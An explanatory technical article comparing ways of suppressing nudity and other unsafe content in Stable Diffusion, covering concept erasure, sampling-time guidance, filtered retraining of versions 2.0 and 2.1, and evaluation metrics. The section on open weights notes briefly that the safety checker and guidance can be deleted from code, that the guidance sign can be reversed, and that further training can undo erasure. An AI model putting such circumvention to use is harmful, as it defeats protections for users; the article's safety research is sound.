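# Suppressing unsafe concepts in text-to-image models: fine-tuning parts of the model versus retraining on filtered data

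## How text-to-image models make pictures, and where unsafe content can be stopped

A text-to-image model produces a picture to match a written description, called the prompt. Much of the research on making these models safe uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models first released in 2022. Its weights, the numbers a network learns in training, are open, so anyone can download, run and alter them.

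Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions from the web. LAION's creators labelled pictures that might be inappropriate but left them in, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained on them too. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) traced unrequested nudity in the model's output to this training data. Of the 100 training images closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90 percent showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22 percent for the same phrase with fifty different countries. More than 75 percent of the pictures Stable Diffusion made from the prompt "japanese body" showed nudity, compared with an average of 35 percent across countries.

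*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety alignment" to mean adapting a model so that it suppresses harmful pictures while still serving harmless prompts. A filter around an unaltered model may protect users, but it isn't alignment in this sense because the model can still make the harmful pictures.

### From prompt to picture

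When a user types "a red car on a wet street", the first network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to represent pictures and their captions as nearby vectors.

The vectors go to the denoiser, the network that turns noise into an image step by step. In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 it is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then expands it. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) found in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training took much less compute when a separate network first compressed each picture into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent. The denoiser works on latents rather than pixels, and an image decoder expands the finished latent into a picture.

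The denoiser learns by repairing damage. Training takes the latent $z$ of a real picture and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the step, and $a_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows, so a late step is nearly all noise. The denoiser then has to work out which noise went in. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

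$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The symbol $\epsilon_\theta$ stands for the denoiser with weights $\theta$, and $c$ for the caption's vectors. The double bars denote the squared distance between the true noise and the predicted noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that distance over pictures, captions, noise samples and steps. The formula is the same for a nude as for a landscape, so the denoiser gets better at restoring whatever the collection contains.

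To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, asks the denoiser for its prediction, subtracts a little of the predicted noise and repeats, typically for around 50 steps. Left at that, the result often follows the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, supplied the standard remedy. During training they drop the caption at random from some examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a caption and without. At each step of generation the program then computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

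$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

The first term is the prediction without the prompt, the bracket is the change the prompt makes to it, and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. For example, if an entry of the array is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.95. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight $w = s - 1$.) The bracket points towards what the text describes, so a developer can reverse its sign to steer the image away from that content. Several safety methods use this reversal, and only some of them change the model's weights.

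Many newer models replace the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Flow-matching models predict a velocity, the direction in which to move the latent, instead of the noise. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) notes that the guidance formula can use velocities instead of noise predictions.

Inside the denoiser, the prompt acts through cross-attention layers. Each such layer computes

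$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the half-formed image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt's vectors, and $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. Each patch of the image scores every word of the prompt by matching its query against the word's key, the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the patch takes in the words' values in those shares. Self-attention layers use the same arithmetic, but all three inputs come from the image, so they relate a wheel to a bonnet without consulting the text.

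A prompt for rush-hour traffic will produce cars even if it doesn't mention them. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) examined the roles of cross-attention and self-attention layers in such cases by comparing two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt included the word, while self-attention contributed in both cases. An edit confined to cross-attention therefore tends to act on prompts that name the concept, which may suit removing an artist's style but seems weak against nudity that the prompt didn't request.

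### Four places to intervene

The earliest place to stop unsafe content is the training data. OpenAI removed every picture containing people before it trained GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, and Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Training a model from scratch on such data is called filtered retraining. It is expensive, and any mistakes the filtering classifier makes carry over into the model. Schramowski and colleagues also advise against removing all inappropriate material, because a model that was never trained on it would be less able to recognise and avoid it. They have an interest in this advice, since their own method guides the model away from a concept and works only if the model has learned that concept. The disagreement is still real, because filtering aims to keep the model from learning the concept at all.

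A developer can instead take a finished model and change its weights. Concept erasure means altering a trained model so that it no longer produces a named concept, such as nudity. Partial fine-tuning, which trains or directly edits only some of the weights, is the usual way to do it. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a general form of the objective:

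$$\min_\theta \left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{erase}}) - \epsilon_0(z_t, c_{\text{target}}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

A frozen copy of the original model, $\epsilon_0$, predicts noise for a harmless target such as "artist". Training then adjusts the working copy, $\epsilon_\theta$, until its prediction for "Van Gogh" matches that of the frozen copy for "artist". The methods differ in the target they choose and in the weights they update: the text encoder, the cross-attention layers, or the rest of the denoiser, as in one version of Gandikota and colleagues' Erased Stable Diffusion. All of them assume that the network stores different concepts at least partly separately, as *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) states explicitly. Where it doesn't, an edit to one concept will damage others.

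The sampling process, the loop that runs the denoiser, offers a third opening, and here the weights stay as they are. The simplest tool is a negative prompt. The user or developer writes down what should not appear, and the program puts the prediction for that text, $c_n$, where the guidance formula would have the prediction without a prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_n) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_n)\right]$$

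Each step now moves away from $c_n$ and towards the user's prompt $c_p$. *Differential Vector Erasure* points out that this fails when the prompt is short and names the forbidden concept itself. The two predictions are then nearly equal, so the bracket shrinks towards zero and leaves the prediction for the negative prompt, which produces the forbidden picture.

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method of Schramowski and colleagues, keeps the ordinary formula and subtracts a correction inside the bracket:

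$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\right], \qquad \gamma = \mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

The new text $c_S$ is a fixed list of twenty terms, including "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "cruelty". At each step the denoiser makes three predictions, one without text, one for the user's prompt and one for the list. The factor $\mu$ sets how strongly the correction pushes each entry of the latent away from the list. It is zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the unsafe one by at least a threshold $\lambda$, so the correction acts only on the parts of the latent that lean towards the listed content. Most settings also delay the correction by some steps so that the composition can form first. They also add momentum, which strengthens the correction when it keeps pushing in the same direction.

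The strength of this guidance is adjustable. Schramowski and colleagues defined four presets, from one that starts after 15 steps and mostly removes superficial blood to one that corrects strongly from the first step. On prompts that had produced nudity, they found that the medium preset added something like a bikini and the stronger ones added progressively more clothing. A negative prompt has no such strength setting, and using it for safety takes up a feature that people want for ordinary purposes. But according to *When Safety Collides* (2026), guidance methods of this kind either handle one category of harm or combine the keywords of several, and so overlook how the categories interact.

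The last safeguard is a filter, on either the prompt or the finished picture. Prompt filters look for forbidden words, but there is fairly strong evidence that a prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether the picture will be unsafe. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran several sets of prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had three experts label each picture for nudity, violence and horror. Five hundred prompts from the message board 4chan, all rated highly toxic by an automatic text score, produced unsafe pictures 23 percent of the time. Prompts from an image-sharing site did so 41 percent of the time, though fewer than 2 percent of them were highly toxic. Much of the abuse on 4chan was opinion that described nothing to draw. Output filters check the picture itself. Stable Diffusion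 1.4 came with one, a "safety checker" that replaces explicit images with black ones. *When Safety Collides* reports that both kinds of filter remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which attackers write to evade them.

### What open weights change

A company that hosts a model runs the sampling loop and the filters on its own machines, where users can't access them. When the weights are open, everything runs on the user's computer. The safety checker is a separate network that a script calls after the decoder finishes, and Safe Latent Diffusion is an extra term in the sampling loop. A user can remove either by deleting a few lines of code, and the model then generates what it would have without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that such methods may be unsuitable for open-source release.

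The image site Lexica apparently generated images without restriction. When Schramowski and colleagues gave it prompts whose results they knew the safety checker would withhold, it produced the pictures. They also recognised that anyone could misuse their own method by reversing the sign of the guidance, which gives a model that makes mainly inappropriate images.

Filtered retraining and concept erasure can't be switched off this way, because they change the weights that people download. However, anyone who has the weights can train them further, so Gandikota and colleagues' claim that nobody can circumvent their erasure, even with access to the weights, is too strong in general. Further training takes more work than deleting a line of code, but how much more is an open question.

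### Measuring what disappears and what breaks

Researchers usually test whether a model still makes unsafe pictures with I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of prompts collected by Schramowski and colleagues. They searched Lexica for 26 keywords covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and took the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each keyword. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts written by real users. Only 1.5 percent of the prompts have toxic wording, yet automatic detectors judged 39 percent of the pictures from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 inappropriate. When Chen and colleagues made one picture per prompt, their annotators found nudity in 15.5 percent of the pictures, or about 730. Most of the other prompts are of little use for checking whether nudity has been removed.

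Nobody labels every picture by hand, so the counts depend on detectors. NudeNet, the most common detector for nudity, looks for exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Researchers choose which parts count and the minimum score. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) counts any body part with a score above 0.45. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), the same edited model shows nudity in 6.87 percent of its pictures at the loosest threshold, 3.42 percent at 0.5 and 0.21 percent at the strictest. Failure rates from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the settings match.

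The detectors also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues checked NudeNet against their human labels and found it right 81.8 percent of the time. Only 16 percent of those pictures contained nudity, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right 84 percent of the time. For violence and other themes, many papers use Q16, a classifier that errs towards calling pictures inappropriate. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that Q16 and NudeNet together wrongly flag roughly 9 percent of pictures on I2P, so a model that made no inappropriate pictures could still score above zero.

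From such counts researchers compute the erasure proportion:

$$EP = \frac{N_{\text{original}} - N}{N_{\text{original}}}$$

$N_{\text{original}}$ is the number of unsafe pictures from the original model, and $N$ is the number from the altered model on the same prompts. A fall from 800 to 200 is a 75 percent reduction. If the altered model makes more unsafe pictures than the original, the figure is negative. Because the measure is relative, a 75 percent reduction can leave 200 unsafe pictures or 2, depending on how many the original model made.

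Two further scores describe the damage to everything else. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, passes a large set of generated pictures and a set of real ones through Inception, an image-recognition network, and compares the statistics of the features that come out. In the notation of *MRI Image Generation Based on Text Prompts* (2025):

$$FID = \lVert \mu - \mu_w \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma + \Sigma_w - 2(\Sigma\Sigma_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

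One set of pictures has average features $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (how the features vary together), the other has $\mu_w$ and $\Sigma_w$, and $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. The CLIP score measures how close CLIP places each picture to its prompt, and a higher score is better. For both measures, researchers usually generate pictures from the captions of COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. There is no standard number of captions, and papers use between 480 and 30,000.

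Small differences in FID mean little. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained several hundred image models and found that retraining with a different random seed changed FID 3.2 times as much as generating new pictures from the same model. They advise treating any gap below about 1.3 percent, or roughly 0.2 points at a score of 17, as inconclusive. Their models generated pictures from category labels rather than prompts, so the exact figure may not apply to Stable Diffusion.

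COCO captions are poorly suited to measuring the side effects of erasing a concept. They describe things like kitchens, dogs and buses, and *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) observes that most of them are only weakly related to whatever a developer erases. The damage tends to fall on closely related concepts. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that models with "koala" erased also go wrong on tree kangaroos, and *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "red car" affects red buses. An average over thousands of unrelated captions would barely reflect either effect. For nudity, the related concepts presumably include swimmers, medical drawings and classical sculpture, which are also rare in COCO.

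Even on ordinary prompts, the two scores can miss obvious errors. Yousaf and colleagues show pictures from a safety-tuned model that lack the yellow beak specified in the prompt or show the wrong number of vases, yet get higher CLIP scores than the original model's correct pictures. They prefer TIFA, which turns each prompt into questions about objects, counts, colours and positions and checks the picture against them. In their comparison, one altered model's FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23 while its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6.

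## Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1: retraining on filtered data

Papers on concept erasure often cite Stable Diffusion 2.0 as their example of retraining on filtered data. Stability AI released it on 24 November 2022. According to the release notes (Stability AI, 2022), the denoiser had as many parameters as in version 1.5, but the company trained it from scratch and paired it with a new text encoder. Because the data and the encoder changed together, it is hard to tell which caused the losses that users soon noticed.

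### How the filter scores a picture

Stability AI didn't have to build a filter, because LAION had already scored the pictures in its collection. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier for pornographic and sexualised pictures, and each picture in the collection comes with the classifier's score between 0 and 1. *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how this small network uses the vector that CLIP produces for a picture, rather than the pixels, to estimate how likely the picture is to be NSFW ("not safe for work"), with 1 meaning NSFW. Developers can still use the classifier to clean new collections by following NVIDIA's guide, *NSFW Classifier*.

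To get training examples, Schuhmann and colleagues searched an older collection for pictures that CLIP placed close to certain keywords. They sorted about 682,000 pictures into five categories: neutral, drawing, porn, hentai (pornographic anime) and "sexy". The first two counted as safe and the rest as unsafe, so the classifier learned to give high scores to merely suggestive pictures. They also added harmless works from WikiArt, an online collection of paintings, to the drawings.

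The paper reports that an earlier classifier, which worked on pixels, caught 96.45 percent of unsafe test pictures and wrongly rejected 7.96 percent of safe ones. LAION replaced that classifier with the CLIP-based one. LAION's tags mark 3 percent of the whole collection as NSFW.

Stability AI set its own threshold, punsafe=0.1, which its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* (the description published with the model) calls conservative. The filter keeps only pictures that score below 0.1, so it would discard a beach photograph with a score of 0.3, even though the classifier rates it as more likely safe than not. The pictures also needed a score of at least 4.5 from a separate model that predicts how attractive people find an image.

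The filter covered only sexual content. Schuhmann and colleagues had also used the Q16 classifier to detect violence and other disturbing themes in the collection, but the model card doesn't mention any filtering based on those results.

### From 2.0 to 2.1

Only the denoiser was trained from scratch. The text encoder was OpenCLIP-ViT/H, a version of CLIP that LAION had trained on public data, and its weights stayed fixed. The denoiser trained first on small pictures and then on larger ones, as the first row of the table shows. Each step used 2,048 pictures, so the base model processed about 1.1 billion pictures at 256 pixels and 1.7 billion at 512, counting repeats.

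| Model | Starting point | Further training | Filter (punsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0-base | untrained denoiser | 550,000 steps at 256 pixels, then 850,000 at 512 | 0.1 |
| 2.0 for 768 pixels | 2.0-base | 150,000 steps, then 140,000 on a subset of 768-pixel pictures | 0.1 |
| 2.1-base | 2.0-base | 220,000 steps | 0.98 |
| 2.1 for 768 pixels | 2.0 for 768 pixels | 55,000 steps, then 155,000 | 0.1, then 0.98 |

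The 768-pixel model also learned to predict a different quantity. Instead of the noise $\epsilon$, it predicts

$$v = \sqrt{a_t}\,\epsilon - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$$

where the symbols have the same meaning as in ordinary noise prediction. When there is little noise, $v$ is almost the noise itself, and when there is a lot, it is almost the clean latent with its sign reversed.

Only version 2.0 was retrained on filtered data, although versions 2.0 and 2.1 are commonly described together as the filtered models. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), for instance, contrast the unfiltered version 1.5 with a filtered 2.1 in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*. Version 2.1 began from the finished weights of 2.0, and most of its further training used a loose threshold of 0.98, which removed only images the classifier scored as almost certainly unsafe. The documentation makes this easy to miss. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*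 gives both thresholds in its first sentence, but its section on training data, which matches the version 2.0 card, mentions only the strict threshold of 0.1. For the smaller model, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 220,000 further training steps, all at 0.98.

Version 2.1 came out on 7 December 2022, less than two weeks after 2.0. Stability AI explained in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the strict filter had removed many pictures of people, so users had to work harder to generate people. It blamed false positives, harmless pictures that the classifier had scored as unsafe. That fits how LAION built the classifier, since ordinary photographs of people probably look more like the "sexy" examples than landscapes do. Stability AI also said the new data had improved pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, which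 contain few people and so give a nudity filter little to remove.

### What users lost, and why

Many users considered version 2.0 a step backwards. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* reported that "a regression" was one of the milder comments on the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit. Creative Bloq quoted one user who wanted individuals to make their own choices about explicit content, and another who argued that a model can't create something it wasn't trained on. A third complained that every other classical painting triggered the filter. That user may have been thinking of the safety checker that came with version 1, because the safe examples for LAION's classifier included paintings.

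The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported the reply of Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder. Mostaque was worried about child abuse imagery. A model that has learned what both children and sexual pictures look like might combine them, and the developer of an open model can't supervise its use. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," Mostaque wrote. This is a strong argument for filtering even if not every sexual picture is harmful, provided the filter removes enough of them to keep the model from learning the concept.

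Users also found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular game artist, to a prompt no longer had the expected effect. Many of them assumed that Stability AI had removed artists from the data. Mostaque denied this. According to Fortune (2022), he said that cleaning the training data had reduced the sexual content, while a change in how the model encoded data had affected artists and celebrities. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, whose private training data, according to Mostaque, contained many celebrities and artists. LAION's data had far fewer. The Algorithmic Bridge claimed that the company had deleted artists' names from the captions, but offered no evidence.

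Mostaque's explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. If the encoder hardly distinguishes "Greg Rutkowski" from other names, the denoiser has little to connect with the artist's pictures. But version 2.1 kept the same encoder, and Stability AI advertised it as much better at art styles than 2.0 and able to handle many of the old prompts. If that is right, the wider data or the extra training must have restored some of the styles. The strict filter may therefore have removed some art along with images of people, but the company published no measurements that would show whether it did.

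The evidence for a general loss of quality is also weak. Lu (2024) states as fact in *MACE* that version 2.0 is worse on ordinary content than earlier versions. Gandikota and colleagues say only that users report a possible effect on quality, and that the high cost of retraining makes it hard to trace a change in the model to a change in the data. This would require training two models that differ only in the filter, as later experiments did on a smaller scale.

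Mostaque did not expect the filtered model to stay free of sexual content. He told critics that they could fine-tune it on such pictures themselves, and compared the model to a pizza base that users could top as they liked. A community group called Unstable Diffusion was already planning to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque reasoned that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. For example, Stability AI made version 2.1 by loosening its filter and training the existing model further, without starting again.

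### What the retraining cost

The version 2 model card lists 200,000 hours of training on A100s, Nvidia chips used for training AI, and estimates the emissions at 15,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The company used 256 of these chips, so the training would have taken about 33 days of continuous running. Gandikota and colleagues give a lower figure of 150,000 hours for version 2.0, but they cite the model card for version 1.4.

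The mix-up is understandable because the heading above the 200,000 hours still reads "Stable Diffusion v1". The heading seems to be left over from the older card, while the numbers are new. A version 1 card by Rombach and Esser lists 150,000 hours and 11,250 kilograms in the same places. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* also reported 150,000 hours for the original model, citing Mostaque. At his assumed price of about $4 an hour, 200,000 hours would cost around $800,000.

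An attempt to repeat the training also supports the higher figure of 200,000 hours. In *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, Patel, Yuen and colleagues report that MosaicML trained a comparable model for $47,700, which they call an eightfold saving on Stability AI's reported number. At about two dollars an hour, the run took roughly 24,000 hours. Eight times that is about 190,000 hours, much closer to 200,000 than to 150,000.

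They estimated that training the base model alone would take 21,000 hours and cost less than 42,000 dollars. The actual run cost slightly more because it included evaluation and restarts after hardware failures. Part of the saving came from computing the latents and caption vectors once, before training, instead of each time a picture was used. Stability AI's total may also include the 768-pixel model, which would make the saving look somewhat larger than it was. Even so, retraining a model of this size cost much less than the usual figure. For a company that already has the data and the software, the loss of useful pictures may be a bigger objection to filtering than the cost of computing.

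### How much unsafe output remained

Schuhmann and colleagues expressed confidence that a model trained on images filtered with their safety tags would not be unexpectedly unsafe, but they also warned developers not to rely on the tags to produce a truly safe collection. Results from version 2.0 support the warning.

Schramowski and colleagues compared it with version 1.4. On neutral prompts combining a country's name with the word "body", the share of pictures showing nudity fell from 36 to 12 percent. On the sexual prompts in I2P, the share that detectors judged inappropriate fell only from 35 to 29 percent, and across all seven I2P categories it rose slightly, from 39 to 40 percent. So the filter seems to have been much better at preventing nudity that nobody requested than nudity that the prompt led towards.

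Part of this contrast comes from differences in measurement. The I2P figures count a picture as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16 flags it, and Q16 flags many things that a nudity filter is not meant to remove. Gandikota and colleagues counted only exposed body parts and found that the number of pictures showing them fell by nearly half.

Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, extended the comparison to 2.1, using ten pictures per I2P prompt:

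| Version | Sexual prompts | All I2P prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 23% | 36% |
| 2.1 | 22% | 35% |

Their figure for version 1.4 on sexual prompts is six points below that of Schramowski and colleagues, although both teams used the same prompts and detectors. That gap is as large as the one they found between versions 1.4 and 2.0, so these percentages are only rough. Results for the worst prompts hardly changed between versions. In a group of 25 sexual prompts, the worst one would be expected to produce inappropriate images 87 percent of the time with version 1.4 and 86 percent with 2.0.

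The looser filter of 2.1 did not raise the rate. This is consistent with Stability AI's statement that the readmitted pictures were mostly false positives, though detectors this coarse could also have missed a small increase.

Brack and colleagues conclude that guidance during sampling works better than filtering, and these numbers support that. Their method, which steers each picture away from a list of unwanted concepts, reduced the rate for sexual prompts to 5 percent on version 1.4. The same guidance reduced it to 4 percent on version 2.0 and 3 percent on 2.1, so filtering did not make guidance less effective. These results give little support to the view, which Brack and colleagues share with Schramowski and colleagues, that removing unwanted pictures from the training data makes a model worse at avoiding them. Filtering might still make guidance less effective if it removed a concept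 completely, which LAION's filter did not.

Wu and colleagues compared models released over a longer period. They took 1,334 prompts from five sources, made ten pictures per prompt with each version, and used Stable Diffusion's own safety checker to identify unsafe pictures. The average share of unsafe pictures was 20.9 percent for version 1.5, 14.4 percent for 2.1 and 11.3 percent for Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model from July 2023. The choice of prompts may exaggerate the improvement. For 400 of them, the team kept only prompts whose existing picture a detector had flagged, which selects for the failures of the older model that made the picture. The drop from 2.1 to XL can't be credited to filtering, because Stability AI didn't publish how it chose XL's training data.

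In their examples, 2.1 produced fewer sexual pictures than 1.5 when a prompt used explicit words, but "low-poly art by Bouguereau", which names a nineteenth-century painter of female figures, still produced nudes. When a prompt named the erotic comics artist Milo Manara and added "with clothes", the model drew clothes that left the breasts or genitals uncovered. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model associated certain artists' names with nudity. One possible reason is that LAION's classifier, which had learned to treat paintings as safe, gave painted nudes low scores. But the researchers didn't test 2.0, so the nudes may instead have entered the training data because 2.1 used a looser filter.

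The two authors who inspected the images found similar levels of violent, disturbing, hateful and political content in all three versions. A prompt for a person with a "deformed and broken body" produced much the same content in each version, though the style and quality differed.

Gender stereotypes were stronger in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL than in 1.5. Wu and colleagues generated 50 faces for each of ten occupations. The faces were all of one gender for two occupations in version 1.5, seven in 2.1, and eight in XL. Pilots, for example, went from 84 percent male in 1.5 to 100 percent in 2.1. A filter that discards many pictures of people could contribute to this if it discards more women than men, but the new text encoder could also be responsible, and the study didn't separate the two effects.

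## Erased Stable Diffusion: fine-tuning chosen layers of the denoiser

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes a finished model and needs only a word for the concept to remove, such as "nudity". Gandikota and colleagues offered it as an alternative to the retraining behind Stable Diffusion 2.0, which they considered too expensive and not very effective. Most of their experiments use the unfiltered version 1.4. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD reverses the sign of guidance to steer away from a concept, but it does this during training and so changes the model's weights.

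### From guidance to a training target

The original model gives each possible picture $x$ a probability $P_0(x)$. It also implies a probability $P_0(c \mid x)$ that the picture shows the concept $c$. Gandikota and colleagues want a new model that makes a picture rarer the more clearly it shows the concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_0(x)}{P_0(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, and it implies a 90 percent chance that the first shows nudity and a 10 percent chance that the second does. With $\eta = 1$, the new model should produce the first picture nine times less often than the second. With $\eta = 3$, it should produce the first 729 times less often, so the picture becomes much rarer but is still possible.

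A diffusion model never computes these probabilities, so the formula needs translating into noise predictions. Bayes' rule replaces $P_0(c \mid x)$ with $P_0(x \mid c)\,P_0(c)/P_0(x)$. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the picture removes $P_0(c)$, which is the same for every picture:

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_0(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_0(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_0(x)\right]$$

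Each gradient is the direction in which a picture would have to change to become more probable. A result known as Tweedie's formula links that direction to the denoiser. At any given noise level, the predicted noise is the gradient multiplied by a fixed negative number. The same equation therefore holds for noise predictions, and it gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_0(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_0(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_0(z_t, t)\right]$$

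Here $\epsilon_0$ is a frozen copy of the original denoiser and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the copy being trained. The bracket is the change that the word "nudity" makes to the prediction. The right-hand side is the ordinary guidance formula with a scale of $-\eta$.

Suppose that for one entry of the latent, the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity", so the concept contributes 0.3. With $\eta = 1$ the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, and with $\eta = 3$ it is $0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$. After training with $\eta = 1$, the new model should predict about $-0.1$ for the prompt "nudity", where the original predicted 0.5.

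Ordinary guidance then enlarges the effect. At a scale of 7.5, the original model would use $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$. If the edited model still predicts 0.2 without a prompt, it would use $0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.3) = -2.05$, so the guidance that normally makes a picture match its prompt would push it away from nudity.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out the loss in full as a squared error:

$$L_{ESD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \left(\epsilon_0(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_0(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_0(z_t, t)\right]\right)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

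At the start the two copies are identical, so the error is $1+\eta$ times the concept's contribution. In the example, the error is 0.6 for $\eta = 1$ and 1.2 for $\eta = 3$, so the squared error is four times as large for $\eta = 3$.

The derivation describes a model that makes nude pictures rarer whatever the prompt, but the loss only corrects the prediction for the prompt "nudity". Predictions for other prompts change only because they use the same weights. Whether ESD removes unrequested nudity, and how much it damages other content, therefore depends on which weights it trains. The loss has no term to protect other content, and *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring both related and unrelated concepts.

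### Two copies and no training pictures

ESD needs no collection of nude pictures because the model can already generate them. For each training update, a public copy of the training script, *train esd class*, picks one of 50 denoising steps at random. The copy of the model being trained starts from pure noise and works towards a picture of the concept, with a guidance scale of 3, until it reaches the chosen step. The frozen copy then makes two noise predictions for this partly denoised picture, one with the concept's name and one without, and the script combines them into the target. The copy being trained makes its own prediction with the name, and the script adjusts that copy's weights to reduce the squared error between its prediction and the target. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses the same sampling settings for ESD, but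 with 200 updates at ten times the original learning rate.

The copy being fine-tuned, which changes as the erasure proceeds, generates the partly denoised latents. This probably helps because the model trains on the latents it will produce after the edit. The frozen copy does not change, so it still provides a meaningful target even when the other copy has mostly lost the concept.

To erase a single painting, Gandikota and colleagues added noise to the painting itself instead of generating an image from a prompt. Erasing *The Starry Night* this way had little effect on Van Gogh's style in general. Erasing several paintings at once began to distort other famous artworks the model had memorised, though it hardly changed pictures that weren't artworks.

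### Which layers to train

Gandikota and colleagues propose two versions of the method. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the denoiser. ESD-u (the "u" is for unconditional) trains the layers that don't take the prompt as input. In the public script, these are all the layers except cross-attention, the output layer and the layers that encode the current step. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESD-u trains 94.65 percent of the parameters, so it is partial fine-tuning only in a loose sense.

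ESD-x suits named styles. Erasing "Van Gogh" with ESD-x removed the style mainly from pictures whose prompt named him. ESD-u also removed features of his style from the work of many other artists, which is a fault if the aim is to stop imitation of one painter.

A user study supports the choice of ESD-x for this purpose. It covered four living or recent artists and one manga series. Thirteen people saw five real works from one of these sources, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another picture came from the same source. Real works scored 3.85 on average, and the original model's imitations scored 3.21. After ESD-x, imitations of the erased style scored 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for negative prompts. Imitations of artists who were not erased scored 2.92 with ESD-x, 2.50 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.44 with negative prompts. ESD-x therefore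 removed more of the intended style and did less harm to the others, though 2.92 is still below the original model's 3.21.

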